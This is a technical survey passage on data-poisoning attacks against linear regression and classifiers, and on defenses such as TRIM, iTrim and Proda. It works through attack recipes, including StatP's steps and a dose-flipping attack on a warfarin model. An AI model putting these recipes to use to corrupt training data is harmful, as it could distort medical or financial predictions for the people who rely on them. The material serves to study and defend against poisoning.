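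*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) presents a defense that filters on gradients instead of features. It trains a model, computes the gradient of the loss for each training example, and finds the direction in which these gradients vary most. It then subtracts the average gradient from each example's gradient and scores the example by the square of the result's component in that direction. It removes some of the highest-scoring examples, retrains, and repeats until the variation is small enough.

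The idea is that poisoned points must pull the model strongly in a consistent direction to move it, and this pull shows up in the gradients even if the features look ordinary. Grouping the points tightly hides them from the nearest-neighbor filter but should make this pattern clearer. If the clean gradients are not too heavy-tailed, the guaranteed bound on the error does not grow with the number of features, as it does for most simple filters.

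Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever against the 2018 attacks. With 1% of the Enron data corrupted, its test error was 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the simpler filters and 3% without poison. That is a large improvement, but the error is still more than twice the clean figure, with a third of the poison used above. Koh and colleagues designed their attacks to pass other filters, so an attacker who optimized against Sever directly might do better.

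*Defending SVMs against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proposes removing outliers with DBSCAN, a clustering method that groups examples in dense regions and marks isolated ones as noise. Poison packed into two locations is dense, so the defense's success probably depends on whether the defender also deletes small clusters that lie apart from the rest.

Koh and colleagues doubted that better outlier detectors would solve the problem, which they traced to the unbounded hinge loss. If 3% of the data were poisoned, a defender who could directly minimize the number of training mistakes would see training error rise by at most about 3 percentage points. Minimizing that count is computationally hard in general, however. A defender could instead use a bounded loss, as Biggio and colleagues proposed in 2014, but an attacker could then try to steer training into a bad local minimum.

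Steinhardt and colleagues' 2017 bound is approximate and needs the clean data, so they recommend it for assessing a defense at the design stage. The later *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* claims the first general certificates for unmodified training procedures that are both sound and complete, meaning that they never miss a successful attack and never report an impossible one. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who changes only labels to alter the prediction for a single example. It proves that computing a data set's exact robustness to this attack is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, and computes upper and lower bounds instead.

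## Poisoning linear regression: house prices, loans and drug doses

In regression the response is a number, such as a price or a dose, so a poisoning attacker can choose how far to falsify it, whereas a classification label is either right or wrong. Two researchers at the University of Wisconsin attacked the simplest regression model a few years before Jagielski and colleagues studied regression attacks at length in 2018.

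### Hiding a warming trend

Machine teaching is the problem of choosing the best lesson for a student when the teacher knows how the student learns. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, treat the poisoning attacker as a teacher with bad intentions. Their attacker starts from the original training data $D_0$ and changes it to $D$ so as to solve

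$$\min_{D}\; R_A(\hat w_D) + E_A(D, D_0),$$

where $\hat w_D$ is the model that the learner trains on $D$. The risk $R_A$ is small when the trained model is close to what the attacker wants. The effort $E_A$ measures how much the attacker changed the data. There is no fixed number of poisoning points, and the attacker may alter existing records instead of inserting new ones.

For most learners, Mei and Zhu replace training with its optimality conditions and follow the gradient, much as Biggio and colleagues did for SVMs in 2012. With ordinary least squares, if the attacker changes only the responses, the trained weights change in proportion to those changes and the best attack has an exact formula, so they don't need a gradient.

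Their example is a record of how many days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen in each year from 1900 to 2000. A line fitted to these 101 points falls by about 0.1 days per year, a sign of warming. The attacker wants the line to be flat. The slope of a fitted line is a weighted sum of the responses, in which the weight of year $t_i$ is

$$a_i = \frac{t_i - \bar t}{\sum_j (t_j - \bar t)^2},$$

with $\bar t = 1950$ as the average year. Years at either end of the record therefore affect the slope most.

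The best attack depends on how the attacker measures effort. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the attacker changes each year's figure by 0.1 days for every year between it and 1950, so the figure for 1900 drops by 5 days and the figure for 2000 rises by 5. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker should change only one year, at the end of the record. Mei and Zhu's attacker changes 2000, and the formula gives a rise of about 170 days. Both attacks flatten the line. An analyst looking at the data would spot the second one at once, while changes of 5 days or less would probably pass as ordinary variation between winters.

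Mei and Zhu also attacked an SVM that rates wines, to make alcohol seem to be the only feature that mattered, and a logistic regression spam filter, to make it ignore the word "credit". Their method reached the attacker's target with less effort than a simple alternative. The effort was 370 against 515 for the wines and 232 against 390 for the emails.

Jagielski and colleagues cite this work but still describe their own paper as the first to consider poisoning attacks in regression settings. That claim is too broad, because the lake example appeared in 2015, and Mei and Zhu (2014) had already named linear regression in the abstract of a technical report with the same title, published the previous November. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) repeat the claim in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, where they mention Jagielski and colleagues as the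 only earlier work on regression. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* credits Mei and Zhu as well.

Mei and Zhu assumed an attacker who knew everything about the learner and wanted to change one slope. Jagielski and colleagues added training points to make predictions worse overall, compared attackers who had the training data with attackers who didn't, and tested several regression models on realistic prediction tasks.

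### Moving the response along with the features

Jagielski and colleagues began with the gradient that Xiao and colleagues had derived for LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net, which moves only the features $x_c$ of a poisoning point. They added the derivative with respect to the response $y_c$. In the notation used above for feature selection, with $N$ points in the poisoned training set, it solves

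$$\begin{bmatrix} \Sigma + \lambda v & \mu \\ \mu^\top & 1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \partial w/\partial y_c \\ \partial b/\partial y_c \end{bmatrix} = \frac{1}{N}\begin{bmatrix} x_c \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The attacker already needs the same matrix for the features, so the extra derivative adds almost no computation. The attacker then moves $x_c$ and $y_c$ together along the combined gradient and keeps both inside the feasible box. All features and responses lie between 0 and 1, the range of the training data.

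For ordinary least squares and ridge regression, the matrix does not depend on $y_c$, so the trained weights change linearly with $y_c$. The MSE on clean data is then an upward-opening parabola in $y_c$, which reaches its maximum over any interval at one of the ends. For given features, the most harmful response is therefore always 0 or 1. The remaining difficulty is choosing between these two values and choosing the features.

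### Which way a poisoning point moves

Jagielski and colleagues simplified the gradient for ordinary least squares to show what the attack does. Let $f_0$ be the clean model, with weights $w_0$, and $f$ the poisoned model, with weights $w$. Without a penalty, the poisoned model's MSE on the clean training data equals the clean model's MSE plus the average squared gap between the two models' predictions. The attacker can therefore simply try to widen that gap. If the poisoning points are a small share of the data, the gradient is approximately

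$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial y_c} \approx \frac{2}{n}\big(f(x_c) - f_0(x_c)\big),$$

$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial x_c} \approx \frac{2}{n}\Big[\big(f_0(x_c) - f(x_c)\big)\,w + \big(f(x_c) - y_c\big)(w_0 - w)\Big].$$

A poisoning point above the clean regression line pulls the line up, so $f(x_c)$ is greater than $f_0(x_c)$ and the first formula is positive. The attacker therefore raises $y_c$, which moves the point further from the clean line. In the second formula, the first term moves $x_c$ toward lower predictions, which also widens the distance between the point and the line. The second term moves $x_c$ in the direction the line has already tilted, so the point tilts it further.

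The final formula in the 2018 paper differs from the one above. It has $f(x_c) - f_0(x_c)$ where the preceding line of the derivation has $f(x_c) - y_c$. The two expressions are equal only if the poisoning point lies on the clean line, where it would do no harm. With a single poisoning point they have opposite signs, because the poisoned line passes between the clean line and the point. The printed formula would therefore move the point against the line's tilt, although the paper's explanation is that the point should keep pushing the line in the same direction.

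The line through the origin from the first section shows the size of the error. For the poisoning point at $x_c = 0.5$ with $y_c = 0$, the exact attack gradient is 0.038. The formula above gives 0.041, and the printed one gives 0.019. The formula above differs from the exact gradient because it ignores the poisoning point's own share of the data, which is a fifth here. The mistake probably did not affect the experiments, since the attack uses the full gradient and the simplified one serves only as an explanation.

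### Where to start and what to maximize

A label flip has no single equivalent in regression, so Jagielski and colleagues started from copies of random training points and tried two rules for changing only the response. One replaces $y$ with $1-y$, and the other rounds $1-y$ to 0 or 1. Cleverer ways of choosing the starting features did not clearly improve on random copies.

The rules differ most for records near the middle of the scale. A house priced at 0.45 on the scale from 0 to 1 gets a false price of 0.55 under the first rule, which is close to the true price, and a price of 1 under the second. A small change also leaves the point near the clean line, where the gradient is weak. In the example with the line through the origin, copying the clean point at $(0.5, 0.5)$ and applying $1-y$ gives back the same point, where the gradient is zero, so the attack never starts.

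Rounding 0.5 can give 0 or 1, and the choice affects how much damage the attack does. From $(0.5, 0)$, the gradient leads to the corner $(1, 0)$, where the clean MSE is 0.051. From $(0.5, 1)$, the response is already at its maximum, and $x_c$ moves to about 0.46 and stops. The clean MSE there is 0.005, about a tenth as high, even though the attacker could move both coordinates.

The attacker's last choice is the objective. Jagielski and colleagues compared the one Xiao and colleagues used, the penalized loss on the clean training data, with the plain MSE on a separate validation set. Two starting rules, two sets of variables (features alone, or features and response) and two objectives gave eight possible attacks. The baseline was the adaptation of the 2015 attack, which starts from $1-y$, changes only the features and uses the training loss. OptP is their name for whichever of the eight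 did best on a particular model and data set.

### An attack without gradients

The simplified gradient suggests that good poisoning points lie far from the regression line and close to the corners of the feasible box. Jagielski and colleagues turned this into a much faster attack called StatP. The attacker takes these steps:

1. Estimate the mean and covariance of the training data, which describe where the values lie and how the features vary together.
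2. Draw random points from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance.
3. Round every feature to 0 or 1.
4. Ask the trained model for its prediction at each point, and set the response to 0 or 1, whichever is further from the prediction.

StatP needs no gradients or retraining, and the attacker does not have to know which regression method the learner uses. On the house data, it took about 0.1 seconds, while OptP took 337 seconds for ridge regression and 408 seconds for LASSO. On the loan data, it took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 160 seconds for OptP on LASSO.

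StatP requires the attacker to query a trained model, which Müller and colleagues consider unrealistic in many settings. They found that it barely affects nonlinear models. When 10% of the training data came from StatP, the MSE of a neural network rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. StatP places its points in the corners of the feature space, where real records are rare, so a flexible model can fit them without changing its predictions elsewhere. A linear model has to change its slope to fit these points, which shifts its predictions on real records too.

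### Three data sets

The experiments used one medical data set, one financial and one on property:

| Data set | Response | Records available | Features after encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | Dose of a blood thinner | 5,700 patients | 167 |
| Loans | Interest rate | 887,383 loans | 89 |
| Houses | Sale price | 1,460 houses | 275 |

The encoding replaces each category, such as a house's neighborhood or a loan's purpose, with one column of 0s and 1s per possible value. Jagielski and colleagues split 1,400 records from each data set into thirds for training, validation and testing, so each training set had about 467 clean records. They tested poisoning rates from 4% to 20% in steps of 4 percentage points, or about 19 to 117 added points, and averaged the results over five runs. They attacked ordinary least squares, ridge regression, LASSO and the elastic net, and chose the regularization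 strength by cross-validation, which trains on part of the data and checks the error on the rest.

### House prices and loans

The next table gives the MSE of LASSO at a 20% poisoning rate for the attack variants the paper lists. The baseline is in the top row.

| Starting response | What moves | Objective | Houses | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1-y$ | Features | Training loss | 0.054 | 0.027 |
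| Rounded | Features | Training loss | 0.172 | 0.033 |
| $1-y$ | Features and response | Training loss | 0.052 | 0.029 |
| Rounded | Features and response | Training loss | 0.172 | 0.032 |
| $1-y$ | Features and response | Validation loss | 0.369 | Not listed |
| Rounded | Features and response | Validation loss | Not listed | 0.038 |

On the house data, the best attack reached an MSE of 0.369, almost seven times that of the baseline. The square root of 0.369 is 0.61, so the typical error was about 60% of the price difference between the cheapest and the most expensive house in the data, compared with about 23% for the baseline.

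Rounding the starting response by itself more than tripled the damage on the house data. Moving the response as well added nothing, as the parabola argument predicts, because moving a response that starts at 0 or 1 usually doesn't increase the damage. Starting from $1-y$ and moving both the features and the response gave only 0.052, even though the response should eventually have reached an end of the range. The search may have stopped early, in the flat region near the clean line.

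Replacing the training loss with the validation loss made the largest difference, raising the MSE on the house data from 0.052 to 0.369. Jagielski and colleagues do not explain why, but the likely reason is the number of columns. A model with 275 features and 467 clean records can fit those records fairly well and still predict badly for new houses, so an attacker who uses only the training loss misses much of the damage. On the loan data, which have 89 columns, the validation loss improved the attack on LASSO by only 17.5%.

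The best result, an MSE of 0.369, was oddly the same at poisoning rates of 12%, 16% and 20%, although the number of poisoning points nearly doubled over that range. The paper's text attributes this result to the rounded start, but its tables list $1-y$.

The largest increase in MSE over a clean model was a factor of 155.7. Jagielski and colleagues do not say which model and data set produced it, but it was probably LASSO on the house data. If so, the clean MSE was about 0.0024, a typical error of about 5% of the price range. For ridge regression on the house data, the best attack multiplied the MSE by about 60.

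The attacks did less damage on the loan data, where the best one raised the MSE to only 0.038. A linear model fits these data poorly even without poisoning, so the same absolute increase in MSE would be a smaller ratio, but the absolute increase was also smaller. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that an attacker has less room to place points far from the clean records when those records are already scattered than when they lie close to a straight line.

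The researchers picked the best of the eight variants separately for each model and data set. Of the six winners for ridge and LASSO, five used the rounded start, five moved the response as well as the features, and each of the two objectives appeared in three. An attacker with the real data could run all eight and keep the best, but one without it might choose the wrong variant, and on the house data a wrong choice eliminated most of the damage. Gradient attacks should always be compared with a label flip, but the paper does not report how much harm the rounded copies do before any gradient step, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the gradient.

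StatP usually did less damage than OptP, but it did 11% more with LASSO on the loan data and about the same with ridge regression on the warfarin and loan data. When Jagielski and colleagues repeated the 2015 PDF experiment, StatP beat the gradient attacks on ridge regression by 40%. Because StatP uses less information than the gradient attacks, these results are good evidence that the gradient attacks stopped well short of the best possible poison.

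### Poison designed on other data

Jagielski and colleagues also tested an attacker with limited knowledge, who designed the poisoning points using a substitute sample from the same data set. The table gives the resulting MSE divided by the MSE from the attack designed on the real training data. A value above 1 means the attack designed on the substitute sample did more damage.

| Data set | Attack | LASSO | Ridge |
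|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | OptP | 1.09 | 1.30 |
| Warfarin | StatP | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Loans | OptP | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Loans | StatP | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| Houses | OptP | 1.78 | 0.48 |
| Houses | StatP | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Most of the ratios are close to 1, so keeping the training data secret gave little protection, as in the PDF experiment of Xiao and colleagues. The exception is ridge regression on the house data, where OptP lost half its effect. Jagielski and colleagues left this for future work.

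OptP did more damage with substitute data than with the real data in five of six cases, including 78% more for LASSO on the house data. A perfect attack would do at least as much damage with the real data, because the attacker could insert the same points. Either the search got stuck in a poor local maximum or it tuned the points too closely to one sample. With five runs, some of the variation may also be chance.

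These results say nothing about an attacker who has to guess the learning algorithm.

### Corners of the feasible box

The 0-to-1 box limits each column separately, so it allows combinations that no real record has, such as a house in two neighborhoods at once or one with the largest floor area and the lowest price. The paper describes no rule to keep the columns that encode one categorical variable consistent, and StatP rounds each column on its own.

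Jagielski and colleagues describe their poisoning points as similar to the clean data. StatP draws them from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as the clean data, but then rounds them to the corners, which removes much of that similarity. Müller and colleagues describe the result as a few isolated clusters of extreme values, and *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* points out that defenses that reject extreme values can detect these attacks.

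### Warfarin doses

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but too much of it causes bleeding, so patients need an accurate dose. The model in this experiment predicts the weekly dose from a patient's demographic data, genes and other medication. Jagielski and colleagues poisoned the model with OptP at a rate of 20% and compared each patient's predicted dose with the clean model's prediction.

| Percentile of patients | Dose from the clean model (mg per week) | Change in dose, ridge | Change in dose, LASSO |
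|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 15.5 | 32% | 37% |
| 25th | 21 | 88% | 93% |
| 50th | 30 | 151% | 139% |
| 75th | 41.5 | 274% | 224% |
| 90th | 52.5 | 460% | 359% |

The patients are ranked separately in each column, so the patient with the median dose may not be the one with the median change. For LASSO, the dose changed by at least 139% for half of the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth. The 139% is the median, although the paper's text calls it an average.

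The percentages give the size of each change but not its direction. Most changes above 100% are probably increases, because a dose can fall by more than 100% only if the model predicts a negative amount, which a linear model can do. For a patient on 30 mg per week, a 139% increase would mean about 72 mg.

Even at a lower poisoning rate of 8%, the dose changed by about 75% or more for half of the patients.

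These figures are for a model that had no defense and that nobody checked. In the same study, a defense called TRIM kept the MSE within 1% of the clean model's. Even without a defense, a clinic would probably notice a new model that more than doubled the dose for half of its patients.

A poisoning rate of 20% is also high for this data set. According to Müller and colleagues, 59 contributors compiled it, so the average contributor supplied 1.7% of the data, and poisoning 20% would take about twelve average contributors. Müller and colleagues tested an attack at 2%, roughly one contributor's share. The attacker takes records from a substitute sample, picks those whose doses are closest to either end of the permitted range, and moves each dose to the opposite end, leaving the features unchanged. The attacker needs neither a gradient nor access to the model.

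Across seven regression methods, this attack raised the median of the mean absolute error from 8.5 to 11.1. The number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct one fell by about 21%. On average over 26 data sets, 4% poison doubled the MSE of most of the methods. The two studies measure error differently and use different amounts of poison, so they do not show how much more a gradient attack would damage the warfarin model than this simple flip does.

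## Defending regression by trimming large residuals

Jagielski and colleagues tested three existing methods against OptP, their strongest gradient attack. Two of them, Huber regression and RANSAC, were developed to fit data with outliers and predate research on poisoning. Security researchers designed the third, RONI ("reject on negative impact"), to defend spam filters. None of the three worked reliably, so Jagielski and colleagues proposed TRIM, which repeatedly refits the model to the points with the smallest residuals.

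### Why the older defenses failed

All three methods try to limit the influence of points that do not fit.

- Huber regression changes the loss. It squares small residuals (a residual is the gap between a point's response and the model's prediction), but beyond a threshold the loss grows only in proportion to the residual.
- RANSAC fits a model to a small random sample and counts how many of the remaining points lie far from it. If there are too many, it discards the model and draws a new sample.
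- RONI trains a model with and without each point, and rejects the point if including it makes predictions on a small validation sample much worse.

The table shows each defense's MSE with ridge regression on the house prices, as a multiple of the clean model's MSE. The Huber and RONI figures are products of ratios that Jagielski and colleagues report.

| Defense | MSE relative to the clean model |
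|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Huber | About 198 |
| RONI | About 71 |
| RANSAC | 4.7 |
| TRIM | Within 1% of the clean model |

Huber regression more than tripled the damage, and RONI increased it by 18%. RANSAC helped a lot but still left the error almost five times too high. A fourth method, a robust regression algorithm with provable guarantees, gave such erratic results that the researchers left it out of their graphs. In the worst case, its MSE was 63,087 times that of the undefended model. Its guarantees assume that the features are uncorrelated and have no extreme values, which was not true of these data.

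Jagielski and colleagues attribute the older methods' failures to "inliers", poisoning points that resemble the clean data. This can't be the whole explanation, because TRIM deletes only points far from its fitted model and still removed nearly all the damage. Most of the harmful points must therefore have been far from the clean line. A better explanation is that the older methods compare each point with a model that the poison has already shifted. Once the line has tilted toward a group of poisoning points, their residuals shrink and those of the genuine points grow.

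The Huber loss caps the effect of a large residual but not of extreme features, because a point's pull on the weights is its capped residual multiplied by its features. The house data have 81 features before encoding, so a real house can have at most 81 nonzero columns, but an attacker who may use any point in the feasible box can set all 275 columns to 1. The penalty may also have contributed, since the threshold is the only Huber setting that the researchers describe tuning.

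An experiment by Müller and colleagues fits this explanation. Their attack on the warfarin data did not change the patients' features. With 2% poison, it raised the mean absolute error of ridge regression from 8.49 to 10.99, but that of Huber regression only from 8.40 to 8.46.

RANSAC needs at least one sample without poison. At a poisoning rate of 20%, a random sample of 25 points, the smallest size tried, contains no poison about 0.4% of the time. But 25 points are too few to determine the housing model's 275 weights and bias, which takes at least 276. A sample of that size would be free of poison about once in $10^{27}$ draws.

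RONI tests points one at a time, which worked against spam messages containing a whole dictionary because a single message had a large effect. But when an attacker adds 117 points to 467, removing any one of them changes little. The validation sample of 50 points may also contain poison.

### The TRIM algorithm

TRIM looks for the $n$ training points that a linear model can fit best, where $n$ is the number of clean points. It minimizes the learner's usual penalized loss over the weights and the choice of points at the same time:

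$$\min_{w,\; I}\; \mathcal{L}(D_I, w) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |I| = n.$$

Here $D_I$ is the chosen subset of the $N = n + p$ training points. Without a penalty, statisticians call this least trimmed squares. Checking every subset is impossible, so TRIM alternates between choosing points and fitting weights:

1. Pick $n$ of the $N$ points at random and train the model on them.
2. Compute the residual of all $N$ points under the current model, and keep the $n$ points with the smallest residuals.
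3. Retrain on those points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops changing.

A point that TRIM drops in one round can return in the next, because each round selects from all $N$ points. The loss never rises, because choosing the points with the smallest residuals cannot increase it for the current weights, and retraining cannot increase it for the current points. Since there are only finitely many subsets, the algorithm must stop. In the experiments it took a few dozen rounds at most.

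We can illustrate one round of TRIM with the line through the origin from the first section. Four clean points lie at $x = 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 1,\ 1$ with $y = x$, and the attacker has added a point at $(1, 0)$. The defender knows that one point is poisoned, so TRIM keeps four of the five. Suppose the random start leaves out one of the clean points at $(1, 1)$. Fitting the other four gives a slope of $1.5/2.5 = 0.6$.

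| Point | Residual at slope 0.6 | Residual at slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, $(0.5, 0.5)$, two copies | 0.2 | 0 |
| Clean, $(1, 1)$, two copies | 0.4 | 0 |
| Poison, $(1, 0)$ | 0.6 | 1 |

The poisoning point has the largest residual, so TRIM drops it, restores the missing clean point and fits a line with a slope of 1. The next round keeps the same four points, and the algorithm stops with the correct line.

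If the attacker instead adds two copies of $(1, 0)$, a poisoning rate of 33%, the outcome depends on the random start. Suppose TRIM starts with both poisoning points and the two clean points at $x = 0.5$. The line fitted to these four points has slope 0.2, which gives absolute residuals of 0.2 for the poisoning points, 0.4 for the clean points at $x = 0.5$, and 0.8 for those at $x = 1$. TRIM therefore keeps the same four points and stops. The clean MSE is 0.4, compared with 0.12 for an undefended fit to all six points, so the defense makes the model worse.

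Of the 15 possible starting subsets, nine lead to the correct line, five lead to the line with slope 0.2, and one gives a tie. The published algorithm uses a single start, but a defender can guard against a bad one by running TRIM from several starts and keeping the result with the lowest loss. Here the correct line has a loss of 0 on the points it keeps, and the line with slope 0.2 has a loss of 0.1.

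### Results on houses, loans and warfarin

For ridge regression and LASSO, TRIM's MSE was at most 1% higher than the clean model's on all three data sets. With LASSO on the house prices, it was 6.4% lower, probably because TRIM also deleted some genuine houses with unusual prices. Among the older methods, Huber regression's MSE was up to 1,295 times TRIM's, RANSAC's up to 75 times and RONI's up to 71 times.

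TRIM was also the fastest. On the house data it took 0.02 seconds on average, compared with 0.33 for RANSAC, 7.86 for Huber regression and 15.69 for RONI. Each round of TRIM requires only one ordinary fit and one sort.

These results depend on two conditions that favor TRIM. Jagielski and colleagues gave it the exact number of poisoning points, and they tested it against an attack designed for an undefended learner. That attack pushes points far from the line, with no penalty for making them easy to spot.

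### What the theorem guarantees

The accompanying theorem makes no assumptions about the data or the attack, except that there are fewer poisoning points than clean ones. Let $\hat w$ be the weights at the global minimum of the trimmed problem, $w^\star$ the weights trained on clean data alone, and $\alpha = p/n$ the injection ratio. Then there is a set $D'$ of $(1-\alpha)n$ clean points for which

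$$\text{MSE}(D', \hat w) \;\le\; \left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{tr}}, w^\star).$$

The proof starts from the fact that the clean data set is one of the subsets TRIM could choose, so the lowest trimmed loss is no higher than the clean loss. The chosen subset has $n$ points, at most $\alpha n$ of them poisoned, so at least $(1-\alpha)n$ are clean. The squared residuals of these clean points cannot add up to more than the total for the subset. Dividing by $(1-\alpha)n$ instead of $n$ gives the factor, which simplifies to $1/(1-\alpha)$.

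| Poisoning rate | Injection ratio | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.2% | 1.04 |
| 16.7% | 20% | 1.25 |
| 20% | 25% | 1.33 |
| 33% | 50% | 2 |

Jagielski and colleagues give a factor of at most 1.25 for $\alpha$ up to 20%, but their experiments used poisoning rates up to 20%, where the factor is 1.33. For ridge regression and LASSO, the right-hand side also includes the penalty, which loosens the bound.

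A more serious limit is that the theorem applies only to the global minimum, which TRIM may not find. In the example with two poisoning points, the clean loss is 0, so the theorem implies that the global minimum fits at least two clean points exactly. The true line does, but TRIM can stop at the slope of 0.2, which fits no clean point exactly.

The bound also covers only some of the clean points. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the MSE on $D'$ should be close to the MSE on all the clean data, because both sets come from the same source. This would be reasonable for a random subset, but the poison affects which points trimming keeps.

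Suppose a model $y = wx$ is fitted to ten clean records. Eight have $x = 0$ and $y = 0$, and the other two have $x = 1$, with responses of 1 and 0.9. The feature could mark a rare category, such as a neighborhood with only two houses in the data. The clean model has a slope of 0.95 and an MSE of 0.0005. An attacker adds two points at $(1, 0)$, an injection ratio of 20%, and the defender correctly sets TRIM to drop two points. The trimmed loss is lowest when the two genuine houses are dropped, because a slope of 0 then fits the remaining ten points perfectly.

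The theorem holds, because the eight records at $x = 0$ have an MSE of 0. But the MSE on all ten clean records is 0.181, which is 362 times the clean model's. Without any defense, the slope would have been 0.475 and the clean MSE 0.046, so even solving the trimming problem perfectly gives about four times the clean MSE of no defense. An attacker who can match the number of genuine records in a small group can make trimming delete that group if the false records are more consistent with one another than the genuine ones are. Data with many encoded categories, such as the house prices, probably contain many small groups.

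### Guessing how many points to remove

Müller and colleagues object that a real defender does not know how many points are poisoned, or whether any are. To test the effect of wrong guesses, they poisoned the warfarin, loan and house data with their response-flipping attack at an injection ratio of 4%. They then ran TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10%, in steps of 2 percentage points, and measured the error on a separate test set.

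The test error was lowest when the guessed number of poisoning points was correct. A guess that was too low left some of them in the data, while one that was too high caused TRIM to delete genuine records too, which removed information needed to fit the model.

The ten-record example shows how much overestimating the number of poisoned points can increase the error. Suppose there is no attacker, but the defender assumes that two points are poisoned and uses ridge regression with a very small penalty. The lowest trimmed loss comes from deleting both houses in the rare neighborhood and setting the slope to 0. This raises the clean MSE to 0.181, the same as under attack.

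Defenders usually tune a setting like this on held-out data, but here the held-out data may contain poison too. Müller and colleagues therefore look at the loss on the training points that TRIM keeps. While poison remains, raising the guess removes points with very large residuals, and this loss falls steeply. When the poison is gone, further deletions remove ordinary points, and it falls only slightly. The graph therefore bends sharply near the true share of poison. Their method, iterative TRIM or iTrim, looks for the bend:

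1. Choose the largest share of poison that seems possible, and a set of evenly spaced guesses from zero up to that share.
2. Run TRIM with each guess and record the loss on the points it keeps.
3. Take the first guess at which this loss differs from that of the previous guess by less than a threshold $t$.
4. Run TRIM with that guess.

They set $t$ to 0.001 after finding that values from 0.0001 to 0.05 worked about equally well when all features and responses lay between 0 and 1.

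The rule as printed picks a guess one step too high. In the five-point example, the training loss is 0.143 if the defender assumes no poisoning points, 0 for one and 0 for two. The first guess whose loss barely differs from the previous one's is two, although the correct answer is one. The extra step matters little when the guesses are close together. In the evaluation they ran up to 14%, and if there were six of them, as the researchers state for their timing test, they were 2.8 percentage points apart. The published code may apply the rule differently.

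The threshold also limits which attacks iTrim can detect. Removing 2.8% of the points lowers the average loss by more than 0.001 only if their squared residuals average more than about 0.036, or residuals of about 0.19. Poisoning points with residuals below a fifth of the response range would therefore barely bend the graph.

### iTrim on 26 data sets

The evaluation used 26 data sets, each with at least 1,000 records and between 2 and 248 features. Three came from the 2018 study, and the others covered topics such as aircraft control, fuel consumption and concrete. For larger data sets, Müller and colleagues used a random sample of 10,000 records. They trained seven models: ridge regression, LASSO, the elastic net, Huber regression, a neural network, kernel ridge regression and a support vector regressor, the regression version of an SVM. They tested poisoning rates from 0% to 10%.

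To imitate a cautious defender, they set TRIM to remove 14% of the records and capped iTrim at 14%. Both defenses reduced the damage, and iTrim gave a lower error at every level of poison. Its advantage was largest when there was little or no poison, because TRIM then deleted many genuine records. As the true share of poison approached 14%, the two gave similar results.

The table shows the mean absolute error on the warfarin data with 2% poison.

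| Model | Clean data | Poisoned, no defense | Poisoned, iTrim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 |
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 |
| Huber | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 |
| Support vector regressor | 10.85 | 12.52 | 11.19 |

With iTrim, the median model gave an acceptable dose to as many patients as it did when trained on clean data. Huber regression did almost as well without any estimate of the poisoning rate.

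Trimming can easily defend against the response-flipping attack in this evaluation, because the attack produces about the largest residuals possible without changing the features. The experiments show that iTrim solves the problem of an unknown poisoning rate when the poison is conspicuous.

One run of iTrim took 1.6 minutes on average using six processor cores, compared with 0.02 seconds for a single TRIM run. The iTrim figure covers several TRIM runs and includes nonlinear models that take longer to train. Its running time is also negligible compared with the months it can take to collect a data set.

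### Proda and its cost

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, address a different weakness of TRIM, its reliance on one random start. Their defense, Proda, draws enough small random groups that at least one is almost certain to contain no poison:

1. Draw $\beta$ random groups of $\gamma$ points each and fit a model to every group.
2. For each model, keep the $n$ points closest to it and refit the model to those points.
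3. Choose the refitted model with the lowest MSE on the points it kept.

Proda combines RANSAC's random samples with one round of TRIM. In the six-point example, a group without poison gives the correct line, which then has the lowest error, so Proda would almost certainly avoid the trap.

If the poisoning rate is $r$, a group of $\gamma$ points contains no poison with probability about $(1-r)^\gamma$. To keep the chance that every group contains poison below $\delta$, the defender needs

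$$\beta = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\!\big(1 - (1-r)^{\gamma}\big)}$$

groups. Wen and colleagues use $\delta = 10^{-5}$. A group must have at least one more point than there are features, or it can't determine the model. They found that results became stable only when $\gamma$ approached the square of the number of features.

The next table gives the computing time at a poisoning rate of 20%. It assumes a speed of 1,000 groups per second, which matches the paper's published times, although the paper states 1,000 iterations per microsecond.

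| Points per group | Groups needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 38 | 0.04 seconds |
| 28 | 5,900 | 6 seconds |
| 50 | 807,000 | 13 minutes |
| 276 | $6 \times 10^{27}$ | $2 \times 10^{17}$ years |

The last row, which does not appear in the paper, is the minimum for the house data with all 275 columns. Proda therefore can't run on those data at this poisoning rate. At a rate of 4%, it would need about 900,000 groups of the same 276 points, which would take about 15 minutes. Wen and colleagues tested the defenses on only the first three to eight features of each data set because of computational limits.

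The paper describes Proda as taking logarithmic time and TRIM as taking exponential time in the worst case, where TRIM visits every possible subset before it stops. Nobody has observed this worst case. In the paper's own comparison, TRIM took 0.021 seconds on average and was faster than Proda in almost every setting. Proda's running time is predictable, but it grows exponentially with group size and therefore with the number of features.

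Proda did not clearly beat TRIM on accuracy either. With small groups, its MSE was higher than TRIM's on three of the four data sets and the same on the fourth, a set of bicycle rental records. With larger groups, the two defenses gave nearly the same results.

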